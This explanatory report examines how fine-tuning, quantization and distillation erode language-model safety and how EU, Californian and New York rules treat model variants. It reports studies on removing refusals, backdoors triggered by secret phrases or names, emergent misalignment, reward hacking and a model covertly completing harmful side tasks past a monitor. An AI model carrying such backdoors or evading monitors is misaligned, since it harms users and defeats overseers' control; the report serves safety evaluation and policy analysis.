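The starting rates differ because each experiment used its own standing instructions. Training on just ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%.

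The Alpaca and Dolly results matter most for ordinary customers, who don't want to remove a model's refusals and have no reason to suspect that they have. Fine-tuning consistently weakened safety more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a tester who checked only a few subjects could miss the largest effects. Faster training, with larger steps and smaller batches of examples, generally did more harm.

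### Do newer models hold up better?

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer models using only harmless data. Most were LoRA versions trained on 1,600 examples. They counted a version as weakened if its rate of compliance with harmful requests was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original model's, and 84 of the 138 were weakened by this definition.

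| Model | Original's compliance with harmful requests | Weakened LoRA versions | Fully fine-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9 of 15) | 53.5–84.4% (9 of 9) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9 of 15) | 40.6–70.8% (9 of 9) |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9 of 15) | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4 of 15) | Not tested |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10 of 15) | Not tested |
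| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7 of 15) | Not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9 of 15) | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9 of 15) | Not tested |

The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Excluding Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alpaca weakened safety in all 21 LoRA versions trained on it, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of programming tasks in 15 of 21. School mathematics and medical exam questions rarely did harm. After the mathematics training, Llama 3.1 still refused to explain how to rob a bank, but it complied after training on Alpaca. In OLMo 2, however, mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

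Specialised data may not be safe to fine-tune on. In Cao and colleagues' study, the Llama versions trained on mathematics or medicine complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a gentler way to fine-tune, used the same mathematics set on Llama 3.1 8B and reports a substantial loss of safety with ordinary LoRA. The two teams may have trained for different lengths of time or with different settings. A customer who chose a dataset for its good safety record could get either result.

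Chance also affects the result. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed. Compliance rates typically differed by 5 points between runs, and in one case by 26. For 4 of the 40 LoRA combinations, some runs counted as weakened and others didn't. A developer therefore can't test one fine-tuned model and assume that another made in the same way will be as safe.

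Larger models may stay safer after fine-tuning. The most compliant LoRA version of Qwen3-32B accepted 21.9% of harmful requests, compared with 35.8% for the 14-billion-weight model and 33.7% for the 8-billion-weight one. But these models all belong to one family, and the largest one tested is much smaller than the leading hosted models.

### Why the refusals go

A model that stops refusing might no longer recognize harmful requests, or it might recognize them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions and measured

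*d*′ = (difference between the two groups' average scores) / (spread of the scores)

At the last word of the request, the probes separated the two groups as well as before in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last marker that hands the turn to the model, just before the answer, the weakened versions kept a median of only 38% of the original *d*′, compared with 87% for the others, and the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. The models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on how they answered.

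Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, models that had resisted almost every attack became vulnerable to up to 85.7% of them, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. It made little difference whether the examples conflicted with the safety training, didn't conflict with it, or were chosen at random. Removing a few troublesome examples is therefore unlikely to make fine-tuning safe.

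Guo and colleagues suggest that refusals depend on a few directions in the weights near the model's output. They measured sharpness, roughly how strongly a small change to the weights affects the answer. After fine-tuning, the sharpness for refusals in the last layer had risen by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for the science questions. They took this measurement after the refusals had weakened, so the rise could be a result of the weakening rather than its cause. In a more convincing experiment, they copied internal signals between the original and the fine-tuned model and found that the last layer had the most control over whether the model refused.

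Cao and colleagues found that the weakened versions began to differ from the others earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. But the studies agree on the more useful point that a weakened model can still identify harmful requests. This explains why repairs can take little effort. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, and starting the model's answer with the opening of a refusal cut successful attacks by half. It also means testers shouldn't treat a model's ability to label requests as harmful as evidence that it will refuse them.

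### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that has no obvious connection to the training data. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers praised harming people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

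The effect was weaker in most of the open models they tried, and the 20% figure comes from questions selected to bring it out. It also largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on security. The model therefore seems to learn from what the answers imply about its intentions, as well as from the code. OpenAI researchers later linked the behavior to an internal signal for a "toxic persona" and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it.

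Developers have tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training data that openly asks for the bad behavior. The model should then connect the behavior with the instruction and behave well without it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by some of the same researchers showing that the model can still misbehave when a prompt merely resembles that instruction. A test with ordinary prompts would miss this misbehavior.

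### When clean data strengthen poisoned data

Poisoned data are training examples that someone has altered to give a model an unwanted behavior. Clarke and colleagues found conditions in which clean examples greatly strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, although one would expect them to dilute it.

In Clarke and colleagues' simplest experiment, a Qwen model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training longer on Michael's lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

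Their explanation is a simple regression in which a behavior can depend on the task, on the trigger (here the name Michael), or on both:

behavior = *a* × task + *b* × trigger

In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and ties much of the behavior to the task. The behavior then barely appears when someone asks about something else. The clean lists contain the same task without the behavior, which pushes *a*, the weight on the task, toward zero and *b*, the weight on the trigger, upward. The trigger then produces the behavior in any conversation, even without the task.

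The effect doesn't require a teacher model. After training on 600 outdated bird names from an 1838 book, with Michael again as the trigger, Qwen answered Michael in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. That rose to 71.9% when the training data also included 20,000 current bird names for other users.

The effect was much smaller for harmful behavior. Clarke and colleagues used training data in which 20% of the examples showed reward hacking with an inoculation prompt. Misaligned answers under that prompt rose to 15.7%, compared with 6.7% after training on those examples alone, and didn't rise under an ordinary prompt. These experiments used small models and a known trigger, so they don't show how often such backdoors arise by accident. But a company that checks a purchased dataset in a common way, by training on it alone, could find nothing wrong and then create a backdoor by mixing it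 with its own clean examples. It would need to test the model trained on the final mixture.

### Fine-tuning a quantized copy

People with limited hardware often use QLoRA to train an adapter on top of a 4-bit copy of a model. Le (2026) warns in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* that this can substantially weaken refusals, and proposes adjusting the adapter to restore the lost safety.

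It is harder to say how much of the damage comes from the low precision. In the experiments behind the Q-resafe repair, harmful requests succeeded 42.3% of the time against Llama 2 after QLoRA training on harmless data. But Qi and colleagues measured 16.1% after fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on Alpaca without compressing it, so harmless training can do considerable damage at full precision. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of low precision. To separate the causes, a tester would need four versions of one model: the original and the quantized copy, each with and without the same fine-tuning. Someone who sells a quantized and fine-tuned model needs to test only the finished product, since results from either step alone don't reliably predict the effect of combining them.

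### When the developer makes the specialist

Developers who fine-tune their own models have the original model's test results, the training data and the staff to repeat the tests. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind series, built for research in biology and medicine, shows which tests one developer chose to repeat. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with extra training on the life sciences, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) draws some of its evidence from each model.

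| Subject | Evidence in the card |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical risk | Six tests of the new model, which OpenAI rated High but not Critical |
| Cybersecurity | A statement that the model is at or below GPT-5.5's level, without scores |
| AI self-improvement | GPT-5.5's assessment |
| Capabilities outside biology | No new results, because they are comparable to GPT-5.5's |
| Refusal of malicious requests | A description of the training, without test results |

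Reusing GPT-5.5's self-improvement assessment is reasonable, since extra biology data should hardly make a model better at AI research. The missing refusal results are harder to defend. OpenAI trained this model to answer sophisticated biology questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse, while still refusing to help with weapons. That distinction is difficult to teach, and the experiments above show that further training can accidentally change what a model refuses. OpenAI says the model received the same safety training as GPT-5.5, which may have prevented this, but a published refusal rate would be better evidence.

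The model's own refusals also matter more here than usual, because OpenAI doesn't use automatic monitors to block dangerous answers in real time. It relies mainly on restricting access to approved organizations and monitors for misuse afterward. Restricting access greatly reduces the number of possible attackers but gives less protection if an approved user's account is stolen.

The specialist wasn't the strongest version on every dangerous subject. OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically on virology, and it did worse on the virology test than ordinary GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses about ten times as much computing power per question, also beat the specialist on some biology tests. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that the model built for biologists is the most dangerous one in its family for biology.

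OpenAI has since published more evidence. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes four biology tests that the earlier card lacked, one of them on how coronaviruses enter cells. It also has separate sections on cybersecurity and self-improvement, which the earlier card covered in a few sentences.

Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes GPT-6 Cyber as a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents it as better at finding and fixing security flaws while staying within limits set by the researcher. OpenAI thus tried to increase a dangerous capability and strengthen the model's tendency to respect limits at the same time. Astra's test results can't show whether it succeeded at either, and OpenAI published a separate system card for the new model.

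### When a customer makes it

Some developers let customers upload data and pay for a private fine-tuned version of a model. The developer runs the training and keeps the weights, so it can screen the data beforehand, test the model afterward and leave its usual filters in place. The customer can test the model's answers but can't inspect the weights.

Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's data screening in 2023 stopped none of their 100 harmful examples. They told OpenAI before publishing, and its fine-tuning service may have changed since. Better screening would not solve the problem, because the Alpaca and Dolly examples contain nothing a screener should reject.

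Testing the finished model is more promising. The developer can run the same few hundred harmful requests on every customer's model and compare the results with the original's. Customers can't be expected to do this unprompted. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a tutor for high-school students. The company would naturally check whether the tutor explains algebra well, but might trust the original model's reputation for safety. Customer models are usually private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested their safety.

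A developer's automatic test would catch most accidental damage but could pass a model that a customer had sabotaged. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request included a secret phrase. The fine-tuned model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of those that included the phrase.

### When anyone can make it

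Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and publish the result, and the developer cannot test every derivative or put filters around it. Some derivatives are made specifically to remove restrictions. The search company Perplexity published an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek's R1, and others have done the same with models distilled from R1.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to deal with all future derivatives at once. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it. If even that version fell short of a dangerous threshold, derivatives by people with fewer resources should fall short too:

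*c*(future derivative) ≤ *c*(worst version OpenAI could make) < *T*

The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff, good data and several million dollars' worth of computing time, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology with web browsing, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

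| Area | Result after hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point above OpenAI's o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About equal to o3 on average, 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints |

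OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High even with this training. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

On a biology test with long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Someone who tested only the released model might have concluded that it had no useful knowledge.

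The method is a good way to test derivatives that don't exist yet, but its upper limit is only as reliable as the attack used to estimate it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, their software tools were simple, and an attacker could add more pre-training on dangerous material. The limit also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers can apply better training methods and data to the same gpt-oss weights every year. A conclusion from August 2025 therefore needs checking against what attackers can do now.

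Wallace and colleagues also didn't give the other open models the same hostile training, so the comparison may make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is. That bias doesn't undermine the decision to release. They raise a more serious concern themselves, that a series of releases could each add only a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. A fixed threshold would reveal this buildup, which comparing each model with its predecessors would miss.

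OpenAI also relied on tests of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to clear the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. It trained hostile versions of the larger model because that model was more capable. This is a sensible way to test for dangerous abilities, but the study didn't measure whether ordinary fine-tuning makes either model deceptive or careless, and its results can't be used to predict how a particular derivative will behave.

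### Which defenses survive fine-tuning?

Most defenses reduce the damage without preventing it.

| Defense | Measured benefit | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of 100 harmful requests and 21% of their answers | It missed most harmful examples, and harmless data can also weaken refusals |
| Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones | GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0% | The original's rate was 1.8% |
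| Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst answers fell from 31.8% to 19.7% | The original's rate was 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better than 500 |
| Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | Llama 3.1's compliance reached 34–59% instead of 54–84% | The protection weakens as the training data grow |

The figures for screening and safety examples come from Qi and colleagues, the figures for LoRA from Cao and colleagues, and the warning about larger datasets from Guo and colleagues. *RefusalGuard* reports better results from protecting the internal signals connected with refusal while the model learns its new task. On mathematics, its models kept much more of their safety than models trained with ordinary LoRA, and their accuracy was competitive.

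These methods can help a well-meaning customer, and a developer who hosts the training can require them. An attacker who has the weights can skip these methods, so any defense for an open model has to be in the weights from the start. Researchers have proposed several kinds of safety training meant to resist tampering, but in 2024 Qi and other colleagues showed that small changes to an attack could defeat some of them, and that it is easy to overestimate how durable such protections are.

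Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear benefit, since the model's biology scores were about what they would have expected from its general ability. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had more success with much stricter filtering for models of about 7 billion weights. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so a developer who filters the training data should also test the model with web access.

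## What do laws and company frameworks require for each version?

The European Union and California regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models, but neither requires a separate safety test for every version. The duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model, which usually decides for itself whether a changed version needs new tests. Someone who fine-tunes or compresses another company's model almost never has to test the result.

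| Rule | What triggers new testing or reporting | Who must act | When earlier results still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A new model, or a material change to an existing one | Developers that signed the Code | When they are still appropriate, or when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one |
| EU one-third rule | A modification that takes more than a third of the original's training compute | Whoever modified the model | The new documentation need cover only the modification |
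| California's SB 53 | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The frontier developer | The developer's own framework decides |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

### What the EU counts as one model

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, although the provider can contest it.

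These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

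Under the duties, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run. Whatever the same provider does to the model afterwards is "part of the same model's lifecycle", so a developer's own 4-bit copy is legally the same model as the 16-bit original. The developer doesn't need to start a new compliance file for the copy. But if the model is classed as having systemic risk, the Commission expects the developer to assess risk continuously throughout the lifecycle, which includes the copy.

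Siblings are harder to classify. Under this definition, a small model with its own pre-training run looks like a separate model, while one pruned from the flagship looks like a later stage of the flagship. The Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantization and merging weights make the boundary hard to draw.

### When a change requires a new assessment

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted its *Safety & Security Chapter* for the European Commission, and the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, and another if something has "materially undermined" their reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

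Examples of such changes include "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it answers. A pro mode or a new agent harness can therefore require a new assessment even though the weights are the same. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the assessment before releasing the change. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6's weights a month after launch. A replacement like that would require a new assessment only if the change was material, and the developer is the first to judge whether it was.

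Signatories also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose. They don't need to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

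In the chapter's glossary, "model" for risk assessment generally covers the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that people use widely. A signatory would therefore have trouble justifying testing only the strongest version if most customers use a different one. The report to the AI Office must also describe how the versions on the market differ in risks and safeguards.

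GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations have largely focused on the standard public product, with less consistent attention to trusted-access programs, which offer versions to approved customers. This gap matters for specialist models such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, whose safety depends heavily on who is allowed to use them.

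### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code's most important provision for smaller versions of a model lets a signatory do less safety work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The signatory compares the two models separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for less work on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

The signatory first needs a safe reference model. Normally, this model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its report. The signatory must also know the model's design and behavior well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. A model that was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it has not completed the Code's assessment.

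The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The benchmarks must cover both general ability and the particular risk.
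3. The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators before release. Its developer also doesn't have to give independent researchers free access afterwards, publish a summary of its report or send the six-monthly updates. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker uses Anthropic's models as an example. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar protections, it has very little specific work left to do for the two smaller models.

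The conditions are stricter than that summary suggests. OpenAI's Terra scored higher than Sol on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, so OpenAI would have to argue that the lead was negligible or immaterial before using Sol as Terra's reference for biological risk. Luna has lighter safeguards than Sol, which is a known difference under the third condition. Google would find it even harder to call Gemini 3.6 Flash similarly safe to Gemini 3.1 Pro on any risk that depends on autonomous programming, because Flash scored four times as high on long software tasks.

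The third condition counts only "known" differences, so a developer could meet it more easily by barely testing a sibling's behavior. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a wide safety margin where information is lacking, and by disqualifying a model if there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. But the only results the second condition requires are capability scores, which are a poor guide to whether a smaller model deceives its users or deletes their files.

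If the reference model later loses its safe status, the signatory has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped. That can be longer than the gap between releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6, so for most of its time on the market, a sibling could be relying on a reference model that no longer qualifies as safe.

### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when an outsider modifies the model. In principle, the European Commission considers the modifier to be the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

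A common approximation for training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. Suppose the original has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose a small company fine-tunes the model on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, for 30 million tokens in all. Someone else makes a 4-bit copy, using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens as calibration data.

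| Modification | Operations | Share of the original's training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0002% |
| 4-bit copy, plain rounding | No training | 0% |
| 4-bit copy with calibration | About 4 × 10¹⁵, if it counts at all | 0.0000006% |
| **Threshold** | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33.3% |

Both modifiers are far below the threshold. The number of weights cancels out, so the fine-tuner would need to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross it.

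Modifiers who don't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For very large models, this makes the rule stricter for modifiers who lack the information. If the original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier who knows this has a threshold of about 1.7 × 10²⁵, five times the fixed one.

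A modifier who does cross the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new model has it too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties, including assessing risks and notifying the Commission.

The rule is a reasonable guide to when a modifier has built something substantially new, but a poor guide to whether a change affects safety. Training on ten examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests, and rounding a model's weights can change how often it refuses without any training at all. Such changes might well affect systemic risk, one of the Commission's own criteria, but the compute test would not detect them. The guidelines leave some room to look beyond compute, since they treat the one-third figure as only indicative, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes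 it as the specific condition for becoming a provider. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet it and presents the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Who is responsible for a derivative?

Below the threshold, the original provider remains the only provider of the model. The Commission shifts responsibility to the modifier for larger modifications because the original provider can't foresee them, which implies that the original provider should anticipate ordinary ones. Under the Code, signatories' safeguards must likewise withstand "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" to a degree that suits how they release the model, and their evaluations must match the skill of the likely attackers. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release is the kind of test that would meet this requirement.

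This arrangement works only for models with systemic risk. The 8-billion-weight model in the example took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁵ threshold, so nobody has to assess its systemic risk unless the Commission designates it. If its license is genuinely open, the developer is also exempt from most of the documentation duties. The law's gap is widest for models of about this size, which are also the ones in which researchers have most often measured damage from quantization, pruning and fine-tuning.

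When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the developer keeps control of the weights. The Commission notes that this control may be important in deciding who made the modification. If the developer made it, the customer's version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer has to include it in its risk assessment.

A company that builds an AI system, such as a hiring tool, on someone else's model may have separate duties for that system. Those duties don't include testing the model itself for catastrophic risks.

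### California's SB 53

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in effect since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one already in use. A system card that contains the required information is enough.

The statute doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides what qualifies. So OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably use different thresholds, and replacing a model's weights might require a report from one company but not from the other.

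Under the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. That total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the model's developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Smaller ones publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

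The law doesn't prescribe particular tests or forbid a developer to reuse one. If a company's framework allows it to clear a small model using a flagship's test results, the company can say so in its report. But it can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it followed its framework. When it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. These provisions give some legal force to company policies that used to be entirely voluntary.

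Outsiders who modify a model almost always avoid these duties, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach 10²⁶ operations. The original developer has to report only on models that it makes available itself. If an outsider removes the refusals from an open frontier model and publishes the result, neither the outsider nor the original developer has to report to California on the new version.

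California's legislators had considered a stricter rule in an earlier bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is close to a third of 10²⁶, much like the EU's rule, and would also have excluded nearly every derivative that people make today.

### New York and the White House

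The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled version cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, whose definition has no clause on distilled models. To the extent that New York's amended definition follows California's, companies, including developers of small models, get consistent rules that are easier to follow, but the public loses a useful test for deciding which distilled models the law covers.

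The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in the White House accord of September 2026 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and will determine how much the accord adds for smaller versions. An auditor could, for example, check whether a company followed its own rule about when to retest a model, which outsiders can rarely do from a system card.

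### Company frameworks

California leaves the decision about modified models to developers, so the wording of their frameworks matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the frameworks in force in November 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from May and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from September. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised theirs.

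OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless its existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and major changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or publishing its weights. The rule suits small models because it is based on ability rather than size. But OpenAI can only discover that a distilled model is unexpectedly capable by testing it, so the rule works only if every version gets at least a quick test.

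Anthropic's 2025 policy relied more on numerical thresholds. It required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than its predecessors, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

Anthropic (2026) describes on its Transparency Hub how it applied the revised policy to two smaller models that autumn, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5.5 on the company's capability index (167.93 versus 169.12). Since Opus hadn't crossed the higher thresholds for autonomy or for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet hadn't either. It used the same reasoning for Haiku 5.5's ability to speed up AI research.

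For biology and chemistry, Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 with automated tests only, "because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier". Haiku unexpectedly beat the larger Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test on predicting RNA properties. It did poorly at turning those predictions into new designs, so the result probably doesn't undermine the overall conclusion. Still, it shows why a developer should run at least automated tests on a smaller model before relying on a larger model's results.

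Anthropic treated behavior differently from capabilities, writing that a less capable model "can still pose this kind of risk". It tested whether Haiku would carry out a harmful hidden task without a monitor noticing. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Part of the difference came from Haiku declining to try, which Anthropic couldn't have learned by testing Opus. It is sensible to reuse the flagship's results for some capabilities but test the less capable model's behavior directly.

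Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements, so it must explain in that document when a modified model needs a new public report. Its wider safety commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Google's practice in 2026 of comparing a new model with one it had already assessed resembles the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test, but the Code also requires the signatory to show the AI Office how each condition is met.

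Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still shape much of what the AI Office is supposed to enforce. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these decisions as choices that affect safety. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For model families, it could usefully include the decision to rely on another version's test results.

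### What compute thresholds miss

Compute is an especially poor measure for distilled models. When the European Commission counts a student's training compute, it excludes the compute that went into training the teacher. It includes the teacher's work in writing the student's training data, unless those data are public. Suppose that a flagship took 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A separately pre-trained student takes 4 × 10²⁴, and the flagship spends 2 × 10²³ writing private examples for it:

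(4 × 10²⁴) + (2 × 10²³) = 4.2 × 10²⁴

The student's training compute is less than half the EU's threshold, although it learned from a model trained with five times the threshold. If a student instead starts from the flagship's own weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward its total. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their developer made them differently.

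The threshold can miss leading models too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts compute as California does, most of its 2026 models were not frontier models under SB 53, so the law didn't require transparency reports for them. Anthropic published system cards anyway, but a less forthcoming company could have published nothing about such models.

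The EU is better protected against this problem because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact. But a low threshold can cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed 10²⁵ operations. They recommended raising the threshold, adding measures of capability and making it easier for providers to contest the presumption.

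There is still a good case for using compute, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. This lets the EU require providers to give notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. Compute is also harder to misjudge than dangerous ability, which testers can underestimate if they don't try hard enough or if the model hides what it can do. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that the basic compute criterion was fairly straightforward for companies to apply.

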